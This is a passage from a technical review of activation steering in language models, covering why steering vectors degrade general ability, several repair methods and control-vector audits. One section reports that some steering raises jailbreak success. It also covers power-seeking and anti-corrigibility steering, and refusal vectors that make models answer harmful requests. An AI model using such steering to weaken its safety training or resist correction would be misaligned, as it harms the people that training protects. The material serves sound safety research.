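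Xu and colleagues found their own evidence that the choice of vector matters. They trained vectors to increase preference while keeping both prewritten answers likely. On Gemma, these vectors scored 1.85 out of 2 for expressing the AxBench concepts, compared with 1.16 for difference-in-means vectors, and 1.65 against 1.06 on a combined score that included fluency and following instructions. So any push may do damage when it is strong enough, but some vectors achieve far more before that point.

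### Making the same change in a different way

If the push causes the side effects, applying the same vector in a different way should reduce them. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, at the last step of a model, where the final activation is turned into probabilities for the next token. Each possible token has its own vector, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of that vector with the activation. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

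This last operation can produce side effects by itself. Suppose that after "He is my" the model gives "father" 60%, "mother" 10% and "friend" 30%. Adding a gender vector lowers the score of "father" by 1, raises that of "mother" by 1 and doesn't change that of "friend". The new probabilities are 28%, 34% and 38%. "Friend" still gains 8 points, because the total the model divides by has shrunk. A clean intervention would have left "friend" at 30% and split the other 70% between "father" and "mother".

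Park and colleagues propose a method called dual steering, which adds the vector to the average of the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of to the activation. For example, this moves probability straight from "father" to "mother". They proved that among all activations with a given reading for the target concept, dual steering finds the one that changes the output probabilities least, as measured by KL divergence. If the vocabulary also divides neatly into pairs like "father" and "mother" plus neutral words, dual steering changes everything other than the target concept as little as possible.

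The method takes many small steps Δh, each in the direction that solves

(F + εI) Δh = v

F is the Fisher information from the earlier discussion of off-target KL. Solving for Δh gives a step that is smaller in directions that strongly affect the output and larger in the others. The term εI, a small constant times the identity matrix, keeps the equation solvable when the model is almost certain of the next token.

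Park and colleagues compared dual steering with ordinary addition in two models. One was Gemma-3-4B, another small Google model, and the other matches images with text. The concepts included changing English to French and changing a plain verb to its third-person form. In a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", ordinary addition gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" while shifting the model from "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering shifted probability directly from one verb form to the other. Across concepts, when both methods had made the target equally likely, dual steering usually changed the other probabilities less.

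The advantage was smaller for vectors computed as a difference in mean activations. For several concepts, ordinary addition of these vectors already kept the overall off-target distribution fairly stable, although the ranking of individual words could still shift. Most behavioural steering uses such vectors, so it may benefit less.

Because both methods used the same vectors and reached the same level of the target concept, the extra side effects of ordinary addition must come from how it makes the change. They can't come from later layers mishandling an unfamiliar activation, since no layers follow this step. A push can cause side effects through softmax, but that is a separate mechanism from the manifold account, which the experiment doesn't test. Park and colleagues studied word forms, languages and objects in images, so it is unclear how much their method would help with refusal or honesty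 in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

### Prompting for the same trait

A model can also take on a trait through prompting, without steering. If the trait itself interferes with reasoning, prompting for it should lower scores too. Sprejer and colleagues compared prompting with steering by Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a plain-language description of a trait, generates examples with and without it, finds SAE features that distinguish the two sets, and chooses values for those features.

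The team tested 14 traits, including humorous, concise and misleading, on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered every question for every trait, writing out their reasoning first. Another language model graded how strongly the answers showed the trait and how coherent they were.

| Model and method | Trait (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | MMLU accuracy |
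|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trait not requested | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Prompting and Auto Steer | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, trait not requested | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| Prompting and Auto Steer | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Prompting did not reduce accuracy or coherence, while Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 20 points on the small model and 13 on the large one. The obvious conclusion is that the traits are compatible with answering exam questions and that steering caused the loss.

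However, prompting also changed the traits much less than steering did. On the 70B model it raised the average trait score by only 0.02 points, so the result may mostly show that a model keeps its capabilities when its behavior barely changes. Some traits had little room to increase because answers to exam questions already tend to sound professional, analytical and technical.

Combining both methods on the 8B model gives better evidence. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer strengthened the traits from 3.34 to 3.86 and raised accuracy by almost 7 points. If the traits themselves damaged reasoning, accuracy should have fallen. On the 70B model, adding the prompt also raised accuracy but weakened the traits, so that result fits either explanation.

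The losses also varied from trait to trait in ways that the traits' content doesn't easily explain. On the 8B model, steering towards conciseness, diplomacy or persuasiveness left accuracy at about 61%, while humour reduced it to 32% and emotional language to 33%. Steering the model to be educational and accessible reduced it to 25%, though there is no obvious reason a teacher's tone should conflict with academic questions. Auto Steer chooses its features and their values separately for each trait, so it may have pushed the model much harder for some traits than for others.

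These drops probably overstate the loss of knowledge, since missing answer tags counted as errors and the lowest score is no better than guessing. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default steering strength, and a weaker setting might have kept much of the effect on the traits while lowering scores less.

A deeper problem is that prompting and steering may produce the same trait through different parts of the model. Every layer processes a prompt, and the model may become funny in response without using the features that Auto Steer amplifies. In that case, prompting would do no harm even if those features were thoroughly entangled with reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that the trait doesn't require a loss of ability, but not that the steered features are separate from the components that do the reasoning.

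### A comparison of 19 steering methods

Auto Steer could just be a poor tool. Yang and colleagues addressed this possibility with SteerScope, a benchmark they used to compare 23 methods, of which 19 steer activations, two use prompts and two retrain the weights. They applied nearly all of these methods to 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models and rated how clearly the output expressed each concept, from 0 to 2. They also averaged 11 measures of side effects, in areas such as knowledge, mathematics, fluency, social bias and refusal, into one score.

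No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having greater side effects on average. To check that this didn't depend on weighting the 11 measures equally, the team recalculated the average with a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, at least 99.8% of draws had no other method that beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

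The same objection about different routes through the model applies to these results. Comparisons between steering methods partly avoid it, because all of them act directly on activations. Two of the methods in SteerScope, A-PSR and S-PSR, learn a vector and a rule for how strongly to apply it at each token. A-PSR does this at every layer and S-PSR at only one. On the smaller model, with each method at the strength that worked best overall, A-PSR increased concept expression by 1.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.07, while S-PSR increased concept expression by 0.78 points and lowered fluency by 0.38. The difference is what we would expect if one abrupt jump takes activations further from their usual range than many small adjustments do, although A-PSR's additional vectors may also help.

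Yang and colleagues also applied interventions prepared with English data to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-in-means vectors, the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31 points, but the loss of relevance to the user's instruction rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Because the damage more than doubled with no change in the gain, expressing the concept can't be the only cause. Perhaps activations for other languages lie elsewhere in the space, and the same push takes them further from the manifold. A small model may also be more fragile in languages it knows less well. Even with prompting, the loss of relevance grew from 0.11 to 0.20.

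### Honesty and compassion

If the force of the push explains most of the damage, similar interventions for different traits should cause similar losses. Honesty seems to be a counterexample. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty but by only 4 when steering towards compassion. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gives a more mundane explanation than the obvious one, that honesty shares more with factual knowledge because both involve what the model represents as true.

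The researchers first made the model misbehave by instructing it either to hide a mistake it had made or to be dismissive towards users in distress. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. To find the steering directions, they trained a simple classifier to separate good responses from bad ones, which gave nearly the same vectors as a difference in means. The classifier also provided a boundary value, m, for x, the activation's component along the steering direction. Activations with x below m count as dishonest or dismissive.

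The team compared three ways of using the direction. Uniform addition adds the same vector to every token. Target projection leaves a token alone if x is above m, and otherwise moves x to a fixed target well inside the good region. Mirror projection also leaves tokens above the boundary alone, but it moves the others in proportion to their distance from it:

x' = x + 2α(m − x)

Target projection moves borderline tokens much farther than mirror projection does. If the boundary is at 0, the target is at 10 and α is 4, target projection moves a token from −0.1 to 10, while mirror projection moves it to 0.7.

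The table shows how well each method worked and how many points it took off the model's MMLU score, which was 82.2% without steering. With the malicious instructions alone, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty and 25 for compassion.

| Method | Honesty score | MMLU loss | Compassion score | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform addition | 75 | 13 | 78 | 7 |
| Target projection | 77 | 16 | 75 | 4 |
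| Mirror projection | 62 | 3 | 71 | 0 |

The team attributes the 16-point loss to the steering of neutral text. In Llama, tokens from ordinary material such as MMLU questions fall around or below the honesty boundary. Target projection therefore treats many of them as dishonest and moves them to the target, although they need no correction. In this experiment, the target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response.

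Mirror projection supports this explanation. It uses the same direction at the same layer but barely moves borderline tokens, and it reduced capability by only 3 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because mirror projection also restored less honesty. But the honesty gap was smaller on MASK, a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, where mirror projection raised the score from 53.6% to 75.5% and target projection raised it to 81.2%.

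Results from a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, also support this view. Target projection lowered its capability scores by about 0.6 points for honesty and 2.5 for compassion, the reverse of the order in Llama. The two models could be organised differently inside, but if honesty were inherently tied to factual knowledge, one would expect at least some sign of it in both.

Neutral tokens don't explain why uniform addition also reduced capability more for honesty than for compassion, because it has no boundary and pushes every token whichever trait it targets. The strength of the steering is a more likely reason. The team used a coefficient of 4 for honesty and 2 for compassion, where 1 is the average distance between good and bad responses along the steering direction. They also steered the two traits at different layers, so the relative strengths are hard to compare. At higher strengths, steering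 towards compassion with uniform addition also did damage, producing the below-chance MMLU score mentioned earlier.

In a later experiment on toxicity, the team told Llama to insult people and then steered it back towards civility. Uniform addition raised its score for non-toxic language from 20 to 85 out of 100. But when the same strength was applied to ordinary requests, at a slightly later layer, a judge preferred the steered answers to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Target projection achieved a non-toxicity score of 83, and its win rate on ordinary requests stayed between 44% and 51% at every strength tested. Ordinary requests contain little toxicity, so target projection presumably left most of their tokens alone. This suggests that most of the damage from uniform addition came from pushing text that didn't need it, though it doesn't show that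 a strong push towards civility is harmless where it does occur.

Exam questions are neutral about honesty, so it is unclear why they fall on the dishonest side of the boundary. The training examples contrasted admitting a particular mistake with covering it up, so the direction may partly represent something like confession, which is absent from both cover-ups and exam questions. In that case, target projection was pushing chemistry questions towards confession as well as honesty.

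## The case that the steering vector mixes several things

The third explanation for capability loss is that the steering vector itself mixes several things because of how researchers compute it. For example, an honesty vector might also push the model towards confession when it answers chemistry questions.

A difference in means picks up everything that differs, on average, between the two sets of examples. Suppose an activation contains an amount a of the trait, t of some topic and l of answer length, each along its own direction:

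h = a·d₁ + t·d₂ + l·d₃ + everything else

Subtracting one average from the other gives

v = (difference in a)·d₁ + (difference in t)·d₂ + (difference in l)·d₃ + everything else that differs

Whatever has the same average in both sets cancels out. Chance differences don't cancel completely, but they shrink as the sets grow. With 128 examples on each side, the chance difference in any one entry of the vector is typically about an eighth of that entry's spread across examples. More examples won't remove a systematic difference. If every refusal in the data is short and every helpful answer is long, the vector will include a length component.

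The sets of examples that researchers contrast to compute a steering vector often differ in several ways at once. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) computed a refusal vector by comparing refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to ordinary questions, which also differ in topic and probably in length. For a vector meant to shorten reasoning, it compared the shortest 5% of a model's solutions to GSM8K problems with the longest 5%. Easy problems tend to have short solutions, so this vector may partly represent how easy a problem is, and adding it could make a model stop too early on a hard one.

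Using the same questions in both sets removes the difference in topic. Researchers usually extract persona vectors this way, instructing the model to show the trait in one set and avoid it in the other. Even then, a model told to be passionate may also write longer answers and sound more certain.

There is some direct evidence of mixing in refusal vectors. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, made three refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B by different methods, passed each through the weights of individual attention heads, and looked up which words the results favoured. One head consistently favoured words for forbidding. Another favoured words related to harm, for two of the three vectors. The vectors therefore seem to represent both "refuse this" and "this is harmful". (The team picked the clearest words from each head's top 20, and some of the others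 were meaningless.)

### Removing the unwanted part

Suppose an activation has two entries, the trait and something the model needs for arithmetic, and the extracted vector is v = (0.9, 0.4). Adding 5v moves the trait by 4.5 and disturbs arithmetic by 2. The remedy is to project out the second part, which is the same operation as directional ablation but applied to the vector instead of the activations. With b = (0, 1),

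v' = v − (b·v)b = (0.9, 0.4) − 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0)

Adding 5v' still moves the trait by 4.5 and no longer touches arithmetic.

This works only if the behaviour doesn't depend on the second entry. Suppose the target behaviour is admitting doubt. The first entry is the model's willingness to admit it, and the second is its estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, which it also uses when deciding whether to recheck a sum. If the model admits doubt only as far as the smaller of the two allows, then starting from zero

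with 5v: min(4.5, 2) = 2

with 5v': min(4.5, 0) = 0

The projection saves the arithmetic and destroys the behaviour, and no steering strength will bring it back.

A looser dependence is less serious. If the behaviour is the sum 0.8 × (first entry) + 0.6 × (second entry), then 5v produces 4.8 and 5v' produces 3.6. Raising the steering strength by a third restores the full effect and still does not affect arithmetic. If a behaviour only weakens after a projection, a higher strength may restore it, so researchers should try that before concluding that the behaviour needed the removed part.

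In a real model nobody knows b in advance, so researchers have to find the unwanted part indirectly, and they usually search with one particular side effect in mind.

### Vulnerability to jailbreaks

The closest real match to the worked example concerns safety rather than general ability. Steering a model towards something unrelated to refusal can make it easier to jailbreak, so prompts designed to get around its safety training succeed more often. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) starts from an earlier finding by Li, Fastowski and colleagues that the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction predicted how much safety suffered. Ordinary steering vectors seem to have a small component along the refusal direction or opposite to it.

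Li and Kasneci tried the obvious repair, which is to project the refusal direction out of the steering vector. They steered three models towards corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness, and tested each model with plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The repair helped only a little, so they searched for a better direction to remove.

The search started from a random direction. At each step it projected the current direction out of the steering vector, rescaled the result to the original length, and adjusted the direction so that the steered model gave more probability to refusal words, such as "cannot", at the start of its replies to harmful requests. The output on prompts about the target behaviour had to stay close to that of the model with the original vector, and refusals of harmless requests could not increase. Whenever the search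 broke either constraint, that constraint's weight grew.

The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The target behaviours largely survived. On average, the repaired vectors produced 105% of the original change in behaviour on the smaller Qwen model, 88% on the larger one and 113% on Llama. Figures above 100% may be partly due to the rescaling, which strengthens whatever is left. (In the worked example, stretching v' to the length of v would strengthen the trait by 9%.) The refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. The repair also worked against three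 kinds of jailbreak that the search hadn't used.

The result for brevity is perhaps the best evidence of a mixed vector, because a model can give short answers without helping with harmful requests. Steering the smaller Qwen model towards shorter answers raised the success rate of attacks by 8 points. The repair lowered the rate to 12 points below the unsteered model's without making the answers longer.

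The first row of the table is a little too good, though. Removing an impurity should bring the attack rate back to the unsteered level, not 9 points below it. The likely reason is that projecting out a learned direction can add something to a vector as well as take something away. Let the first entry be the target behaviour and the second be refusal, and start with a vector that contains no refusal at all, v = (1, 0). Projecting out r = (0.6, −0.8) gives

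v − (r·v)r = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

Removing a direction from the vector gave it a substantial refusal component. The search objective rewarded removing such directions, because it kept improving as refusal rose past the unsteered level. Some of the gain on the Qwen models is therefore probably added refusal that offsets the harm. This still makes steering safer, but it isn't evidence that the original vector mixed several things.

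When Li and Kasneci steered the larger Qwen model towards power-seeking, their repair could remove all of the added vulnerability to attacks with little loss of the behaviour, but making the model even safer removed much more of it. Steering had raised the success rate of attacks by 9.9 points and the behaviour score by 1.64 on a ten-point scale. Under the strictest limit on changes to the behaviour, the repair lowered the attack success rate to 2.7 points below the unsteered model's and kept 1.52 points of the behaviour gain. Under the loosest limit, the success rate fell by only another 1.3 points, and just 0.65 points of the gain remained.

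The repair did not restore general ability. Steering Llama towards corrigibility lowered its GSM8K score by 6.8 points with the original vector and 6.7 with the repaired one. For self-awareness, the loss grew from 5.9 points to 7.2. The search was not set up to preserve arithmetic, so these losses may still be avoidable. But a single vector's harms to safety and arithmetic seem to have different causes.

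### Incoherent personas

Persona steering does a different kind of damage, which can go entirely undetected on MMLU, the most popular benchmark. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). A language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Amplifying a persona made coherence collapse earlier and more steeply than suppressing one did. Yet MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% of the unsteered model's for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Instruction-following scores did decline, but only after coherence had.

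The MMLU scores may have stayed stable because of where the vector was added, rather than because steering spares knowledge and damages only expression. Izawa and colleagues describe adding the vector only to the tokens of the response. If they ran MMLU the same way and the model answered with a single letter, it would have processed the whole question without steering, and the vector would have had almost nothing to act on. An open-ended response, by contrast, runs to hundreds of tokens, and each steered token influences the ones after it.

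Izawa and colleagues blame the incoherence on adding the vector to the residual stream. Every earlier component writes to that stream, so a persona vector computed there may include a lot that has nothing to do with the persona. They therefore looked for the place where the persona first appears. The persona vector's direction changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and stayed nearly constant in later layers. Within that attention layer, they scored each head by the dot product between its contribution to the persona vector and the whole layer's contribution. In each model, the same three heads had high scores for all six personas.

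They then compared steering those three heads with steering at other places, including the residual stream. To make the comparison fair, they varied the strength at each place and calculated the average trait score it could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the score was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the layer's MLP and 60.7 when they steered the three heads. Across twelve tests per model, covering both amplification and suppression, the heads came first in eleven on Qwen and nine on Llama.

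The exceptions on Llama were all attempts to amplify a harmful persona. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention step scored 56.3, while steering the attention heads scored 38.5. Hallucination is an awkward test because the team's definition of coherence includes the absence of hallucinations, so a model that successfully adopts the persona also loses coherence.

The experiment shows that a model can be funny without becoming incoherent, at least up to a point, but not why the usual vector causes incoherence. The vector for the heads may be purer, as Izawa and colleagues believe. But they add it before the heads' output weights, so the change that reaches the residual stream is always one those heads could have produced. The vector may do less harm because it keeps activations closer to their normal range, which would support the second explanation instead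 of the third.

General ability benefited less consistently. When the team suppressed a persona or amplified a harmless one, steering the heads also did best on MMLU, perplexity and instruction-following. But when they amplified a harmful persona, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores less than steering the heads did. They take this as a sign that harmful responses come from circuits that partly overlap with those for reasoning and following instructions. If so, steering only the components most involved in the persona would still reduce general ability, because reasoning and instruction-following would use those components too.

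### Dropping most of the vector

If most of a steering vector is unrelated to the behaviour it produces, it might be possible to remove most of the vector without losing that behaviour. Cheng and colleagues tried this with refusal vectors on three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They estimated how much changing each entry of the vector would shift the model from its unsteered next word to its steered one, averaging over ten steering strengths from weak to full. Then they set the least influential entries to zero.

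The steering vector could lose about 85% of its entries on Gemma, 88% on Qwen and 96% on Llama and still keep most of its effect in both directions, making the model answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. On Llama, a vector with only 9 of its 3,072 entries left still made the model answer 83% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 87% for the full vector. But it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for the full vector.

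Much of what Cheng and colleagues dropped from the steering vector was probably more of the refusal signal rather than impurities. They found that they could also drop about 40% of the entries at random with little loss, which suggests that the signal is spread redundantly over many entries.

Removing entries from the vector also made the side effects worse. On a general collection of text, the unsteered Gemma model had a perplexity of 12.8. Steering with the full vector raised it to 17.6, and steering with 84% of the vector's entries set to zero raised it to 20.1. Perplexity also rose on the other two models as the vectors became sparser. It should have fallen if the discarded entries had been causing the damage, or if the damage depended only on the vector's length, since setting entries to zero shortens the vector. Perhaps some of the discarded entries had been offsetting the effects of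 others.

So this does not successfully repair either general ability or fluency. A vector's individual entries aren't concepts, so a vector with few nonzero entries can still mix several concepts. The study does support the idea that only part of a typical refusal vector matters for refusal. The vectors that Cheng and colleagues made by different methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet they worked through largely the same connections in the model, with an overlap of about 90% or more, and their most influential entries coincided more often than chance would predict. Since vectors that mostly differ can produce the same behaviour through largely the same connections, much of each vector is probably unnecessary for that behaviour.

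Cheng and colleagues also found that part of the vector's effect inside the model seems largely unnecessary. Steering changes both which earlier tokens the attention heads read from and what information they pass on. When the team froze which tokens the heads read from and let steering change only what they passed on, refusal steering lost just 9% of its effect on average. Freezing those attention patterns might therefore reduce side effects while preserving most of the behaviour, and is worth testing.

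### Spreading the change across components

Of the repairs, Steer2Edit deals most directly with general ability. Sun and colleagues use the steering vector to decide which attention heads and MLP neurons to alter, then permanently change those components' weights instead of adding anything while the model runs.

For each component, they compute g, the cosine between its average output and the steering vector v for that layer. A positive g means that the component tends to push towards the behaviour, and a negative g that it pushes away. The size of the edit is

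λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρs, 0) / [ρ(1 − s)]

where ρ and s control how large the edits are and how many components escape editing. With ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.8, a head with g = 0.10 stays as it was, one with g = 0.20 gets an edit of size 1, and one with g = −0.18 gets an edit of −0.5, which suppresses it. The edit changes a component's output only along v, and in proportion to how much the component was already writing along v for that input. If a math problem leaves a refusal head silent along v, the edited head stays silent too. Ordinary activation addition would push the model towards refusal anyway.

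The team tested refusal of jailbreaks, truthfulness and shorter reasoning on two models each. For refusal and truthfulness, they measured general ability as average accuracy on GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests, one of programming and one of common sense. At equal ability, their edits outperformed the best of three activation-steering methods by 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning.

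One of those three methods used exactly the same vectors as the edits did, so the improvement over it has to come from where in the model the change happens, how large it is there and which inputs trigger it, rather than from a purer direction. This result therefore supports the idea of a mixed vector less than it supports the view that much of the damage comes from steering text that doesn't need it, as the honesty experiments on Llama-3.3-70B also suggested.

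The repair is also incomplete. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the edits with the strongest effect raised refusal of jailbreaks from 49.9% to 88.2% and lowered average ability from 35.5% to 28.0%, a loss of about a fifth. On Llama 3 8B, they raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 40.3% to 53.1% and lowered ability from 65.8% to 62.7%. The loss of ability wasn't proportional to the gain. A variant with a different rule for which inputs trigger the edit raised refusal on Llama 2 to 66.4% and lowered ability by only about 1 point. As with clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1, ability fell substantially only near the top of the range.

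Sun and colleagues also tried to prevent any loss of ability in advance. They adapted AlphaEdit, a method for correcting single facts in a model, which allows only weight changes that don't disturb how the model processes a chosen set of inputs. They protected a set of ordinary requests and edited the model towards refusal. Neither ability (35.0%) nor refusal (50.3%) changed much. A similar attempt on truthfulness also failed.

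This looks like the bad case in the worked example, where the behaviour depends on directions that ordinary tasks also use. Sun and colleagues conclude that the constraint is too restrictive. But AlphaEdit changed only one layer's MLP, while Steer2Edit could change components throughout the model. The edits that mattered for refusal were mainly in attention heads, so AlphaEdit might have failed at that layer even without the constraint. A fair test would protect ordinary requests while allowing edits to attention heads.

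### What a successful repair proves

If an intervention keeps a behaviour but removes one of its side effects, that side effect wasn't essential to the behaviour. One clear example is enough to show this, however many other vectors produce the side effect. By this standard, a model can seek power or answer briefly without becoming easier to jailbreak, and can be humorous at a steering strength that used to make it incoherent. None of these repairs provides an equally clear example for general ability, although Steer2Edit shows that the loss of ability can be smaller than ordinary steering suggests.

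A failed repair proves much less than a successful one, because the loss may be separable from the behaviour even if this repair didn't separate them. When Li and Kasneci projected out the refusal direction, most of the loss of safety remained, but projecting out a different direction removed nearly all of it.

Even a successful repair is evidence only about the behaviour the researchers measured, and a model can keep its score after losing the behaviour that the score is meant to measure. Sun and colleagues scored truthfulness by checking whether the model assigned a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one. In one control experiment, they edited Llama 3 8B so heavily that it scored 0% on all three tests of ability. It still scored 58% for truthfulness, which is higher than the model with the successful edit but doesn't show that it had become more honest.

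Someone who believes in shared machinery can also reply that the repair has shifted the loss to abilities that nobody measured. One sign of this is that when Li and Kasneci repaired the power-seeking vector for the larger Qwen model, the loss on an instruction-following test grew from 1.3 points to 4.2. On the same model, though, repairing the vector that steers away from corrigibility reduced the loss on a trivia test from 7.4 points to 4.4. Since the losses changed in both directions, some of this may be noise, but the method protects only three quantities, so any others can still change.

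The reply that the capability loss has moved elsewhere can't be refuted if it has no limits, since there is always another ability to test. To be persuasive, it has to identify a likely place for the missing loss. Izawa and colleagues' results provide an example, since harmful personas become more coherent but the model does worse on MMLU. Off-target KL is a more general check. If a repaired vector also changes the model's predictions less on a wide range of unrelated prompts, there is less room for a hidden loss on those prompts. If off-target KL stays the same while the measured loss disappears, it is much more reasonable to suspect that the loss has moved.

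## Whether control vectors do the same damage

One way to test whether a capability loss is specific to a behaviour is to steer with a vector unrelated to that behaviour. If a random vector lowers GSM8K scores as much as a refusal vector does, the loss is no evidence about refusal. For the comparison to work, the control vector has to push the model about as hard as the real vector does and be unrelated to the behaviour, and both conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

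### Kinds of control vector

The simplest control is a random vector with the same length as the steering vector. The experimenter draws each entry from a normal distribution, then rescales the result. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the random vector will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

However, a random vector may be an unfair comparison, because ordinary activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, and a random vector lies mainly in those others. A main-variance control instead draws its vectors only from the directions along which activations vary most. Luo and colleagues used random combinations of the top eight directions.

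A shuffled-label control is built the same way as the real vector, except that its link with the behaviour is removed. Steering vectors often come from pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the behaviour and one not. To make the control, the experimenter randomly chooses which answer in each pair counts as positive, then averages the differences as usual.

The experimenter still has to choose a strength for each of these controls. They can give each control the same length as the real vector, or they can match on off-target KL, scaling each control until it changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does.

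### Why equal length is a weak match

The approximate formula for off-target KL given earlier shows what equal length leaves out. To derive it, take one neutral prompt and add a vector v at a small strength c. Let s(w) be the rate at which the log-probability of the next token w changes as the activation moves along v. Then, to first order,

log q(w) ≈ log p(w) + c·s(w)

where p is the model's prediction without steering and q its prediction with it. Off-target KL is the average of log p(w) − log q(w), with each token weighted by p(w). The first-order terms cancel in that average, because probabilities always add up to 1 and every gain for one token is a loss for others. The leading term that remains is

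KL ≈ ½c² Σ p(w) s(w)²

This is half the average squared change in log-probability. Averaged over the neutral prompts, the sum is what Luo and colleagues write as vᵀFv, so that

κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where κ is off-target KL. F, the Fisher information, is the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, a table with one row and one column for each entry of the activation. Matching vectors on length fixes c but leaves vᵀFv free.

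Suppose vᵀFv is 0.04 for one vector and 0.0004 for another, both of length 1. At a strength of 2, the first has an off-target KL of 0.08 and the second 0.0008. The second vector needs ten times the strength to produce the same off-target KL.

Random vectors are probably rather weak controls for such comparisons. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, and only 10 perpendicular directions affect its predictions, all equally. A random vector has, on average, 10/4,096 of its squared length in those directions. A steering vector that researchers selected because it changes the output might have a tenth of its squared length there. At equal length, the steering vector's off-target KL is then 41 times as large. Someone who compared the two would probably find that only the steering vector did much damage, and might conclude that the behaviour was entangled with ability, when the random vector had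 barely changed the model's predictions.

### An audit of an anti-sycophancy vector

Luo and colleagues built these controls into a test called SteerCheck and applied it to a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. They added the vector at layer 28 of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and measured how much it raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions. Then they did the same with 960 control vectors, all scaled to an off-target KL of about 0.1. They set every vector's strength using only neutral prompts, so nobody could tune a control to make it look weak.

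The real vector raised the score by 4.23, and the table shows the results for the control vectors. The cosine spread is the standard deviation of the control vectors' cosines with the real vector, so a value near zero means that nearly all were at right angles to it.

| Control (320 vectors each) | Cosine spread | Score gain at the 95th percentile | Vectors that beat the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
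| Random | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Main-variance | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Shuffled-label | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 |

The team had set the rules for passing in advance. The real vector's average effect clearly beat the random and main-variance controls. It narrowly failed against the shuffled-label controls, because four of those 320 vectors did better, giving a p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. The real vector also had to beat the controls on its seventh-worst question out of 128. There it made the model more sycophantic and failed against all three kinds of control. The overall result was therefore negative, although the team doesn't know how well this last test detects a real effect.

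The narrow failure matters less than it appears to, because many of the shuffled-label vectors were still related to the original vector. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it had similarities between 0.80 and 0.93.

Shuffling leaves so much resemblance because it doesn't fully cancel the direction that all pairs share. Suppose each pair of answers differs by 3 units along that shared direction and by 4 units along a direction of its own. With 100 pairs and random signs, both parts mostly cancel, typically leaving 3 × √100 / 100 = 0.3 of the shared part and 4 × √100 / 100 = 0.4 of the individual parts. The remaining vector has length 0.5, so its cosine with the shared direction is typically about 0.6, either positive or negative. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce the typical size of this cosine, because both parts shrink at the same rate. Across 21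 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, Luo and colleagues found spreads from 0.44 to 0.92.

The random control vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. A random vector is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so any effect that reverses with direction should average out to zero. The remaining increase must come from the disturbance itself, which apparently made the model a little less sycophantic on these questions.

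Reversing the real vector tests how much of its effect comes from general disturbance. The real vector raised the score by 4.23, and the reversed vector lowered it by 3.90. Half the sum of these effects, (4.23 − 3.90)/2 = 0.17, is the part that doesn't depend on the vector's sign. Nearly all of the real vector's effect therefore depends on its sign, and general disturbance can't explain it.

In a later experiment, some vectors passed even this strict test, which would be of little use if none could. A vector for switching from English to French passed every part in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B. None of these passes was robust, since even a slight departure from the assumption that each coin flip is fair would put them in doubt.

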